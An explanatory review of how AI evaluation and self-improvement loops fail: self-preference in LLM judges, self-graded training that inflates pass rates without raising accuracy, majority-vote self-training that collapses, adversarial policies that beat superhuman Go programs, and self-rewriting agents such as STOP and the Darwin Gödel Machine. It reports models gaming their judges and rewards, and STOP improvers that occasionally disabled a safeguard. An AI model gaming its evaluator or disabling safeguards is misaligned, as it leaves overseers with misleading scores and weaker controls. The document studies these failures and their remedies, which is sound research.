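Hiding who wrote an answer helps very little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model judging medical answers ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did, and visible model names accounted for only about 8% of the bias. Judges gave a similar advantage to answers from other models in their family. Detailed grading rubrics don't eliminate the bias either, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The cause might be familiarity, because a model's own phrasing is more predictable to it than other text. Among the most predictable answers, self-preference remained substantial on programming tasks but almost disappeared on health questions.

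### One model as author and judge

Scores can inflate without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a single model revise 23 university application essays five times, scoring each draft and suggesting the changes it then made. People trained in the humanities graded the drafts on the same rubric, three to an essay, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay.

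When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores climbed and stayed high, while human ratings fell in the last round. The judge clearly agreed with people on only one item, grammar and punctuation. The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it saw a single draft without the preceding conversation. The inflation appeared when author and judge could see the same number of earlier drafts. When one saw more than the other, the difference from the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues infer that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The inflation was milder with GPT-4, and human ratings of its later drafts improved.

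Rewriting the judge's instructions may do little to fix this. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running self-improving agents on contract review and code assessment. The code judge gave too much credit for tidy names and comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. An automated optimiser rewrote the judge's rubric over six rounds to bring its scores closer to a set of reference scores, but progress levelled off. Only a constraint on the order of the judge's output gave a reliable gain. Another tuned model had supplied most of the reference scores, so the experiment is weaker evidence about agreement with people than it first appears.

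### A hidden test of self-graded training

The essay experiment relied on opinions about quality. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) instead used problems with a single numerical answer, so each of the model's answers was clearly right or wrong.

The main experiment trains Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, on GSM8K. In each round, the model answers 128 training questions four times each. It then grades its answers without seeing the correct ones, and DPO trains it to prefer the answers it accepted over those it rejected. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning and asked for only a final answer and a short trace, to keep accuracy low and leave plenty of wrong answers for the model to accept when grading. A hidden test compares the model's final numbers with the known answers to 1,319 other questions.

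After two rounds, the share of answers that the original judge accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. True accuracy was 0.21 before training and 0.20 afterwards. In runs of five rounds, on a smaller set of test questions, the share accepted stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

The difference between the pass rate and the accuracy follows from two kinds of error. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and n its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The judge passes the correct answers that it doesn't reject, plus the wrong ones that it accepts:

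pass rate = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a·n

This gap measures how far the judge overstates accuracy, and is unrelated to the quantity that Song and colleagues define. Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and n was 0.036, so

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

After training, f had risen to 0.906 in the run for which Zhou reports the full breakdown, while n was still about 0.035. With an accuracy of 0.202, the gap becomes

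gap = 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716

That was the mildest of the three runs, and their average gap was 0.735. So roughly 70% of the final overstatement existed before any self-graded training, because the judge already accepted about two-thirds of wrong answers. Training then produced wrong answers that the judge accepted even more often. These had a clean layout and bad arithmetic, and were shorter on average than the wrong answers it had accepted earlier, so padding does not explain why it accepted them.

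A control experiment showed that the grading was the cause. Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but used the known answers to choose which attempts to prefer. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the judge's figures and actual accuracy changed by less than 0.01. The judge's figures rose by 0.14 in the comparable run that used its verdicts as the reward, while accuracy stayed flat.

### Why the gap was so large

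Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. The accuracy of a model that is right 20% of the time can be overstated by up to 80 percentage points, but the limit is 10 points for a model that is right 90% of the time. The figure of 0.94 against 0.20 came from a model that Zhou had deliberately handicapped. When Zhou let the same model reason at length on a related set of problems, its accuracy started at 0.836, and the gap after self-graded training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, the model started at 0.893, and its judge slightly understated its accuracy.

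Hard tasks can produce the same conditions without a handicap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs with its normal reasoning and checked them with tests that the judge never saw. About 30% of the programs worked, and the model's own verdicts overstated this by 27.5 percentage points before any training. Even without training, the overstatement rose to 58.8 points when the judge chose the program it rated highest from 16 for each task. The chosen programs passed the tests only slightly more often than random ones (29% against 27%).

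Inflation does not happen in every run either. Zhou repeated the GSM8K training with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both author and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, neither changed significantly.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

Zhou gave the answers to judges that had played no part in the training. These judges would have caught the new errors if the trained model had only exploited peculiarities of its own judge. The last two columns below show the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. The difference would be 0 for a judge that cannot tell them apart.

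| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Discrimination, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Panel: the first three must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

These figures come from the mildest run. Averaged over all three runs, the panel ended up accepting 65% of wrong answers. Llama was affected less than the others. Its false-positive rate rose by nine points, and its discrimination fell partly because it also accepted fewer correct answers.

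A unanimous panel works well if its members make independent mistakes. Suppose that two judges each accept half of all wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. But if both respond to how plausible an answer looks, each might accept 90% of the plausible half and 10% of the rest. Each judge still accepts half overall, but together they pass

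(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 41%

Training that makes wrong answers more plausible moves more of them into the first group. Zhou proves that if the judges share such a signal, this cannot be prevented by any voting rule in which an extra vote in favour never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The data fit the assumption of a shared signal, since all three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent.

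Using the panel as the training reward did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by a larger judge that was not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Combining judgements can help. Song and colleagues found that keeping only answers that passed three grading methods raised the generation–verification gap of Qwen-2 72B from about 2.5 points to 3.7. Their models had not been trained to satisfy those methods.

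### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also tried telling the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject an answer when in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and counted the candidate answer as accepted only if the two matched. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%, measured on 128 questions, even though the judge could still see the candidate answer throughout. When the judge was only told to solve the problem, it could apparently still follow the solution in front of it.

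A judge that commits to an answer in this way can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If its own answer does not depend on the one it is grading, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong

The judge solved these problems with an accuracy of about 0.93, which gives a limit of about 0.07. When instructed to recompute, the judge had a rate of 0.719, about ten times that limit, so it could not have been working independently.

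Completely hiding the model's answer from the judge gave similar results on all 1,319 questions. When Zhou used those verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat under this reward too.

The experiment favoured the remedy in one respect, because the judge was much more accurate than the author. Both had the same weights, but the author answered with its reasoning switched off and was right about 20% of the time, while the judge's own solutions were right about 93% of the time. A model that reasons fully when it answers would not have this advantage when it judges, and would probably repeat more of its own mistakes. The judge would then be less accurate on the questions the author gets wrong, and the limit on false positives would be higher. Majority-vote rewards, which go to the answer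 a model gives most often, have the same weakness, because a repeated mistake counts as agreement.

On the programming tasks, committing first reduced the overstatement of an 8-billion-weight judge from 0.378 to 0.227 when it chose among 16 programs. But it raised the overstatement of the 1.7-billion-weight judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, from 0.588 to 0.637. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common, and Zhou leaves such open-ended work for later.

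### What sets the pace of failure

A stronger judge should take longer to hack, but it is unclear whether its absolute strength matters or only its strength relative to the model it grades. If only relative strength matters, the judge will have to improve along with the model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K. The judges were separate models that stayed fixed during training, and all but one were at least as large as the model they graded. They saw the full solution and answered only yes or no.

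The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairings. Under weak judges, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 0.33 to 0.02. One wrong answer that the 7-billion-weight judge accepted is correct until its last line, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

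Wang, like Zhou, ran a control that based the reward on the correct answers. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 0.054, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct answers, so its flat accuracy is little evidence about the judge.

Judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones before training began tended to be fooled less by the end of it. The correlation over the 12 pairings was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less, but size predicted this poorly across families. For example, training produced 37% of the possible increase in false positives against a Qwen judge with 7 billion weights, and 85% against an OLMo judge of the same size.

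The evidence on how quickly judges are fooled is weaker. In both comparisons that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner. In one, it was fooled 3.5 times as fast, which contradicts the idea that the difference in ability determines the speed. But across all 12 pairings, the data could not formally separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of its advantage over the model.

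These experiments also don't show what happens when the judge is clearly weaker than the model it grades, which is the situation to expect if models improve faster than the people and systems that check them. The only smaller judge Wang used solved the problems about as well as the model it graded. Kenton and colleagues studied weaker judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) and, according to Wang, found that weakening the judge further made models exploit it faster.

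A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can also be a poor predictor of whether training will exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that are given the correct answer. It found that on hard problems, training exploited one judge in all three runs, even though that judge was more accurate than a related one that training exploited only once.

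## Self-play: judging a new version by matches, votes and self-set problems

A judge that reads an answer can mistake a wrong one for a right one. Board games avoid this problem because the rules determine who won, so a program can play millions of games against itself, a method called self-play, and learn from results that are always correct. Developers of language models have tried to reproduce this by having a model set its own problems and by taking votes among its answers. How well this works depends heavily on what replaces the rules in judging the answers.

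### AlphaGo Zero's gate

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go starting from random play. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

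The best network so far, the incumbent, generated the training data by playing 25,000 games against itself per round. Training produced a candidate every 1,000 steps, which played 400 evaluation games against the incumbent. If the candidate won more than 55% of them, it became the new incumbent. DeepMind set the threshold above 50% to avoid promoting a candidate by chance. A candidate exactly as strong as the incumbent would pass about 2% of the time.

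Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and removed the gate. Their program, AlphaZero, continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version to play the next games. The only advantage they mention is that the program no longer waits for an iteration to finish. Removing the gate probably did little harm because a bad update tends to correct itself: the weakened network loses games it had rated as wins, and training on those results improves its estimates. A self-rewarding language model has no such protection, since a model that gets worse may also become worse at grading its answers. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The programs differed in other ways too, so the match does not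 isolate the effect of the gate, but it shows that strong play is possible without one.

### Elo ratings and strategic cycles

DeepMind tracked progress with Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Each player has a rating R, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 200-point lead gives A about a 76% chance of winning. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but 3,055 when the network chose moves alone. This gap shows how much better the search's moves were as training targets.

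Rating each player with a single number assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that self-play makes the same assumption. Self-play trains each version to beat the last one, on the assumption that the new version will then also beat all the earlier ones.

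Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can fail. Suppose version 1 of a program strongly favours rock, version 2 favours paper, version 3 favours scissors and version 4 favours rock again. Each version wins 75% of its decisive games against its predecessor, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's gate. A rating based only on matches between neighbouring versions would rise by almost 200 points each time. After 30 replacements the rating would be more than 5,000 points higher, but the program would play exactly as it did at the start.

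Most games are a mixture. Let φ(v, w) measure how strongly player v beats player w, with a negative value for a loss. In a purely transitive game,

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

where f is a single measure of strength. In a purely cyclic game, the average of φ(v, w) over all possible opponents w is zero for every v, so no player is better than another overall. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every two-player game of this symmetrical, winner-and-loser type is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Self-play can make steady progress in the transitive part while going round in circles in the cyclic part.

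The usual remedy is to train against many opponents. According to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, played against all the earlier players in its league to "avoid cycles". In *JiangJun* (2023), Li, Xiong and colleagues found strategic cycles among successive self-play versions of a program for xiangqi (Chinese chess). They then trained a new program against a weighted mixture of opponents. They tested it and an AlphaZero-style program against opponents trained specifically to beat them, which won 8.4% of games against the new program and 25.5% against the AlphaZero-style one.

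Ratings also need outside opponents. When DeepMind rated its Go programs, it included their matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games among the programs were unrealistically high.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. This result counts against some researchers' expectation that cycles would matter less among the strongest players.

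This adversary learned by playing only against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but not see the weights, and its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It wins by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, because KataGo detects the danger too late. More search makes KataGo less vulnerable, but the adversary still won 72% of the games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

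The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs can beat it, and KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle even though KataGo is superhuman. Human experts have also learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

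- **Practice positions.** KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained the ring attack. This worked well against the original adversary. But a retrained adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even with 65,536 search steps per move. Another adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at a much lower search setting.
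- **Repeated attack and defence.** An adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks harder.
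- **A different architecture.** The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, was the cause. An adversary beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

The weakness appeared in both architectures and in several independently built programs, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A player that misjudges rings faces an opponent that misjudges them too, and neither tries the attack. Every result that KataGo learned from was correct, but its training games rarely tested this weakness. Training an opponent to exploit KataGo was enough to discover the attack, without any human knowledge of Go strategy.

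A high win rate against earlier versions is therefore good evidence that a new version is strong against similar players, but weak evidence about its worst-case performance. A failed attack gives only limited reassurance, because a better-trained adversary might succeed. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources compared with finding new attacks, and they suggest training against a much larger and more varied collection of them.

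### SPIN and the limit set by human answers

Language models have no rulebook that determines which of two answers is better. SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses human answers instead. In each round, the incumbent answers prompts for which the training set already contains a human answer. The new model starts as a copy of the incumbent and trains to increase

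log[ p_new(h) / p_old(h) ] − log[ p_new(m) / p_old(m) ]

where h is the human answer, m is the incumbent's answer, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new model and the incumbent assign to an answer. This is the quantity that direct preference optimisation uses, with the human answer always marked as preferred and the incumbent's as rejected. The new model then replaces the incumbent, and its own answers are harder to distinguish from human ones in the next round.

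Progress stops once the incumbent's answers follow the same distribution as the human answers. The two terms then have the same average whatever the new weights are, so no change can raise the expected difference.

The quality of the human answers therefore limits what SPIN can learn. The method never checks which answer is better, so when the incumbent writes the better one, training still favours the human's. Improving beyond this limit requires better answers from outside or a different evaluator.

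### Absolute Zero: self-set problems checked by a computer

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a Python interpreter as the evaluator. A single language model both sets the problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the program's output. For example, the model might propose a program that reverses a list and then deletes the first item, with the input [1, 2, 3]. Python runs the program and returns [2, 1].

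The model then has to supply whichever part of the problem is missing, by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks the answer by running code or comparing values, so a wrong answer gets no credit, however persuasive the explanation.

The model also receives a reward for setting useful problems. If it solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, the reward is

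1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

The reward is highest for problems that the model only rarely solves. A problem that it solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves seven times gets 0.125. Problems that it always or never solves get no reward, because the model learns little from them.

Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight Qwen models in this way, one general and one specialised in code. The general model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points and the code model's by 15.2, although all the self-set problems were about code. Among the coding versions, larger models improved more, with overall gains of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

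"Zero data" applies only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from large amounts of human text. Python checks only whether an answer is correct, not whether the problem was worth solving. The evidence that the practice was useful came from the benchmarks, which had answers from outside the loop. The reward also doesn't cover other qualities that developers care about. A Llama model with 8 billion weights sometimes produced worrying reasoning during this training, and Zhao and colleagues call for work on safety-aware training.

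### R-Zero: labels by majority vote

Many problems have no program that can check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without one. One copy of a language model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another copy, the Solver, answers each problem ten times. The system treats the most common answer as correct.

If a share p of the answers agrees with the label, the Challenger's reward is

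1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive problems. A problem with five matching answers out of ten earns 1 before the penalty, and one with nine earns 0.2. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

This selection favours problems of medium difficulty, on which the vote is unreliable. Huang and colleagues checked the voted labels for 200 problems from each of the first three rounds against reference answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The problems also got harder over these rounds. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of the first set correctly but only 47% of the third.

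The model still improved for a while. Over three rounds, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose by about 6.5 points, to 49.1. The labels probably remained useful because the vote was more accurate than a single answer. On the third set of problems, 63% of the labels were correct, while no version of the Solver got more than 50.5% right in single attempts.

A separate count used reference answers from Google's Gemini and extended to one more round of the loop. It also included a variant in which a single model both wrote and solved the problems.

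| Round | Correct labels, two models | Mathematics score, two models | Correct labels, shared model | Mathematics score, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

With two models, the score peaked in the third round, when fewer than half of the labels were correct. The shared model did worse in every round, perhaps because a model is overconfident about its answers to problems it wrote. These figures depend on the reference model, and the two counts differ for the third round (63% against 48.8%), but both show a clear decline.

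Wrong labels do not fully explain the later drop in performance. The 0.6-billion-weight version began to get worse after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-weight version kept improving until only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that repeated training on a model's own output may also reduce the variety of its answers and amplify its biases. In their experiments, larger models also declined, but later.

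### Training a model to agree with itself

In R-Zero, the problems change while the labels get worse, so their effects are hard to separate. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, kept human-written problems and replaced only the answers with majority votes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured progress on separate competition problems with known answers.

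This worked well at first. The model's test accuracy roughly doubled at its peak on all three training sets, and on two of them it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the correct answers. Agreement may not explain all of the gain, since Huang and colleagues mention other label-free methods, including some that use random rewards.

On the hardest training set, 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving the model. The agreement reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell, so anyone tracking only the reward would have thought the model had improved dramatically. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. Zhou's self-graded training also inflated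 its reward, but its accuracy stayed flat instead of collapsing.

A simplified example shows how the early gain and the later damage can have the same cause. Suppose that a model faces 100 problems. On 60 of them, the correct answer is its most common one and appears half the time. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most common, and the correct one appears 20% of the time. The model's starting accuracy is

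0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%

Training pushes the most common answer to each problem towards 100% of attempts. Accuracy rises to 60% without anyone providing a correct answer. On the other 40 problems, the correct answer disappears from the attempts, so a checker can no longer find it. Before training, 32 attempts would almost always have included it at least once, and a good checker could have picked it out.

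*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the central step, that a majority-vote reward pushes the model towards the answer it already assigns the highest probability, whether right or wrong. Giving the same answer to every problem is a more extreme result, and it can also destroy the accuracy the model had gained on the first 60.

### Can anything prevent the collapse?

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest was to set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with correct answers, and stop training when accuracy on these peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its peak.

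Another was to compute the majority votes once, using the original model, and keep those labels fixed, so that the model could no longer earn a higher reward by shifting the vote towards its new habits. Training then remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated labels, which suggests that the original model's votes already contained most of what the model could learn by this method.

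They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which they selected without an answer key by measuring how strongly the model's answers agreed with one another. This delayed the collapse well beyond the usual point. R-Zero's filter instead removes problems with strong agreement because they teach the Solver little. The two methods make different trade-offs between reliable labels and problems hard enough to learn from.

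*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that models trained on majority votes learned to insert a consistent wrong answer where the scoring program reads the answer. Their written reasoning remained largely orderly, though, and their scores on programming and general-knowledge tests hardly changed. Collapse can therefore be limited to the measured answer, unlike the nearly random text that Shafayat and colleagues observed.

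Encouraging the model to keep trying varied answers has limited benefit. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if the encouragement treats all answers alike, it leaves their order of probability unchanged. The correct answer can remain among the samples, but it cannot become more probable than a more common wrong answer without some signal that favours the correct one.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes more elaborate safeguards. TTRL-Guard tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before wrong answers dominate it. Co-Rewarding compares answers to related versions of a question and uses a slowly changing teacher model. According to the survey, such methods make the model less likely to reinforce its mistakes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. A mistake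 that the model makes however a question is worded would still pass these checks.

Not every self-training loop declines quickly. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model to reason about images without external training data. The model's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds, and its average accuracy was still improving after five. R-Zero's 4-billion-weight model stopped improving sooner, but five rounds are too few to show that MM-Zero's gains would continue.

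### Where information enters from outside

These systems differ most in what can contradict the model when it is wrong.

| System | Source of the problems | What determines success | What can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | The rules of the game | The result of a game in which an opponent exploits the mistake |
| SPIN | People | Human answers | The human answer, if it is better |
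| Absolute Zero | The model | Running the code | The output of the program |
| R-Zero | The model | Majority vote | More common correct answers from the same model |
| Shafayat and colleagues' method | People | Majority vote | More common correct answers from the same model |

A model can improve without new information. Majority voting uses extra computation to find answers the model already tends to produce, and training then makes the model produce them more reliably in a single attempt. Tree search also uses extra computation to find better moves, but the result of a Go game doesn't depend on the network's confidence, whereas a vote becomes more likely to select a mistake as the model grows more confident in it.

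KataGo's ring problem shows that a correct evaluator is not enough if the system rarely tests its own weaknesses. Absolute Zero may have a similar limitation. Python can mark every answer correctly, but the model sets its own problems and may seldom set the kind that would expose a particular gap. No experiment comparable to the attacks on KataGo has established how serious this is.

Several developers therefore use outside material to guide the choice of problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) presents R-Few, which adds human examples to R-Zero's loop for the Challenger to imitate and the Solver to solve. It also describes SPICE, a method that takes both problems and answers from a large collection of documents. The documents can contain errors, but SPICE does not count a wrong answer as correct just because the model repeats it.

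A small amount of outside information can also be useful. Shafayat and colleagues set aside about 170 problems, or 1% of DAPO. That is far too few to teach a model much mathematics, but it was enough to identify a version worth keeping before further training ruined the model.

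## Programs that rewrite their own code and keep what scores higher

An agent can also use problems with known answers to guide changes to its own code. In the systems below, the model's weights stay fixed and only the harness changes. A harness is an ordinary program, so the obvious way to judge a new version is to run it on some tasks and count how many it solves.

### STOP: an improver that works on itself

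Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program that they call an improver. It takes a utility function u, which gives any solution a score, an existing solution s, which is usually a piece of code, and access to a language model L. It returns a new solution,

s′ = I(u, s, L)

which should score much higher than s. The first version, the seed improver, asks the model for several better versions of s, scores them with u and returns the best.

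An improver is also a piece of code, so an improver can work on it too, given a utility function for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the average score of the solutions that the improver produces on a set D of tasks, which they call its meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u( I(u, s, L) ), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

An improver that produces solutions scoring 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on three tasks has a meta-utility of 0.7. Each round then applies the current improver to its own code:

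I(t) = I(t−1)( û, I(t−1), L )

The improver's code includes the rule for choosing among candidates, so the loop can rewrite that rule too. After ten rounds, one improver kept the three best solutions found so far and varied how randomly the model wrote new ones. Other rewrites used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end.

The main test task was to work out a rule for labeling ten-bit strings from examples, a few of which had wrong labels. Under the rule, a string's label depends on whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. The average score on new instances of the task rose over the rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%.

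GPT-3.5 had started ahead, with a meta-utility of 65% against 61% for GPT-4. Some of GPT-3.5's strategies, such as replacing random pieces of text in each line with a small probability, did little harm to a short puzzle solution but wrecked the improver's longer code. Mixtral declined more slowly because most of its changes were trivial, like better documentation.

Zelikman and colleagues also ran one of the better GPT-4 improvers, without further changes, on five other problems. It beat the seed improver on all of them, though by very different amounts. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

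These transfer tests are better evidence of general improvement than the mathematics in the same paper. Zelikman and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured meta-utility of every improver up to l characters long lies within

ε = √( (l · ln k + ln(1/δ)) / n )

of its true average over all tasks of that kind, where k is the number of different characters and n the number of independently drawn tasks. For improvers of up to 2,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 and δ = 5%, getting ε down to 0.1 would take about 920,000 tasks. The main experiment used five copies of one task.

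Reliable scores required careful scoring code. An early version of that code gave an accuracy above 1,000% when a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format. The models also occasionally wrote improvers that disabled a safeguard.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine selects its versions

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to realistic programming. The system started with a simple agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could view or overwrite only whole files.

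A round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier versions. The parent takes the place of the incumbent.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's log from a task it failed, together with its attempted fix and the test results, and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming job and implements it in its own code, which produces a candidate.
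4. The system runs the candidate on 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, a candidate that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200.
5. The candidate joins the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase.

A separate model reads the log of the agent's failures, although Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the agent could not do this itself. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) notes that some SWE-bench rounds start from a goal written by the designers, such as avoiding empty answers, instead of from the failure log.

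The acceptance rule does not require a candidate to beat its parent, or even to match it. Scores matter later, when the system chooses parents. Each version in the archive gets a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

where a is the share of tasks it solved and c is the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability of choosing a version is its weight divided by the total for the archive, leaving out any version with a perfect score. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours versions that the system has rarely built on. A version that solves 50% of tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves 20% and has none gets 0.047, so the two have almost the same chance.

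Weaker versions are worth keeping because an edit that lowers the score now can still be a useful basis for later edits. A new editing tool might confuse the agent until another change clarifies when to use it. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, and a rule that required a gain in every round would have rejected both.

### Results from 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench whose tasks people had checked to make sure they were solvable, and separately on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The agent had given itself tools for viewing and replacing small parts of a file, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose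 the best.

The comparison with reduced versions of the system uses the smaller sets of tasks from the runs themselves:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

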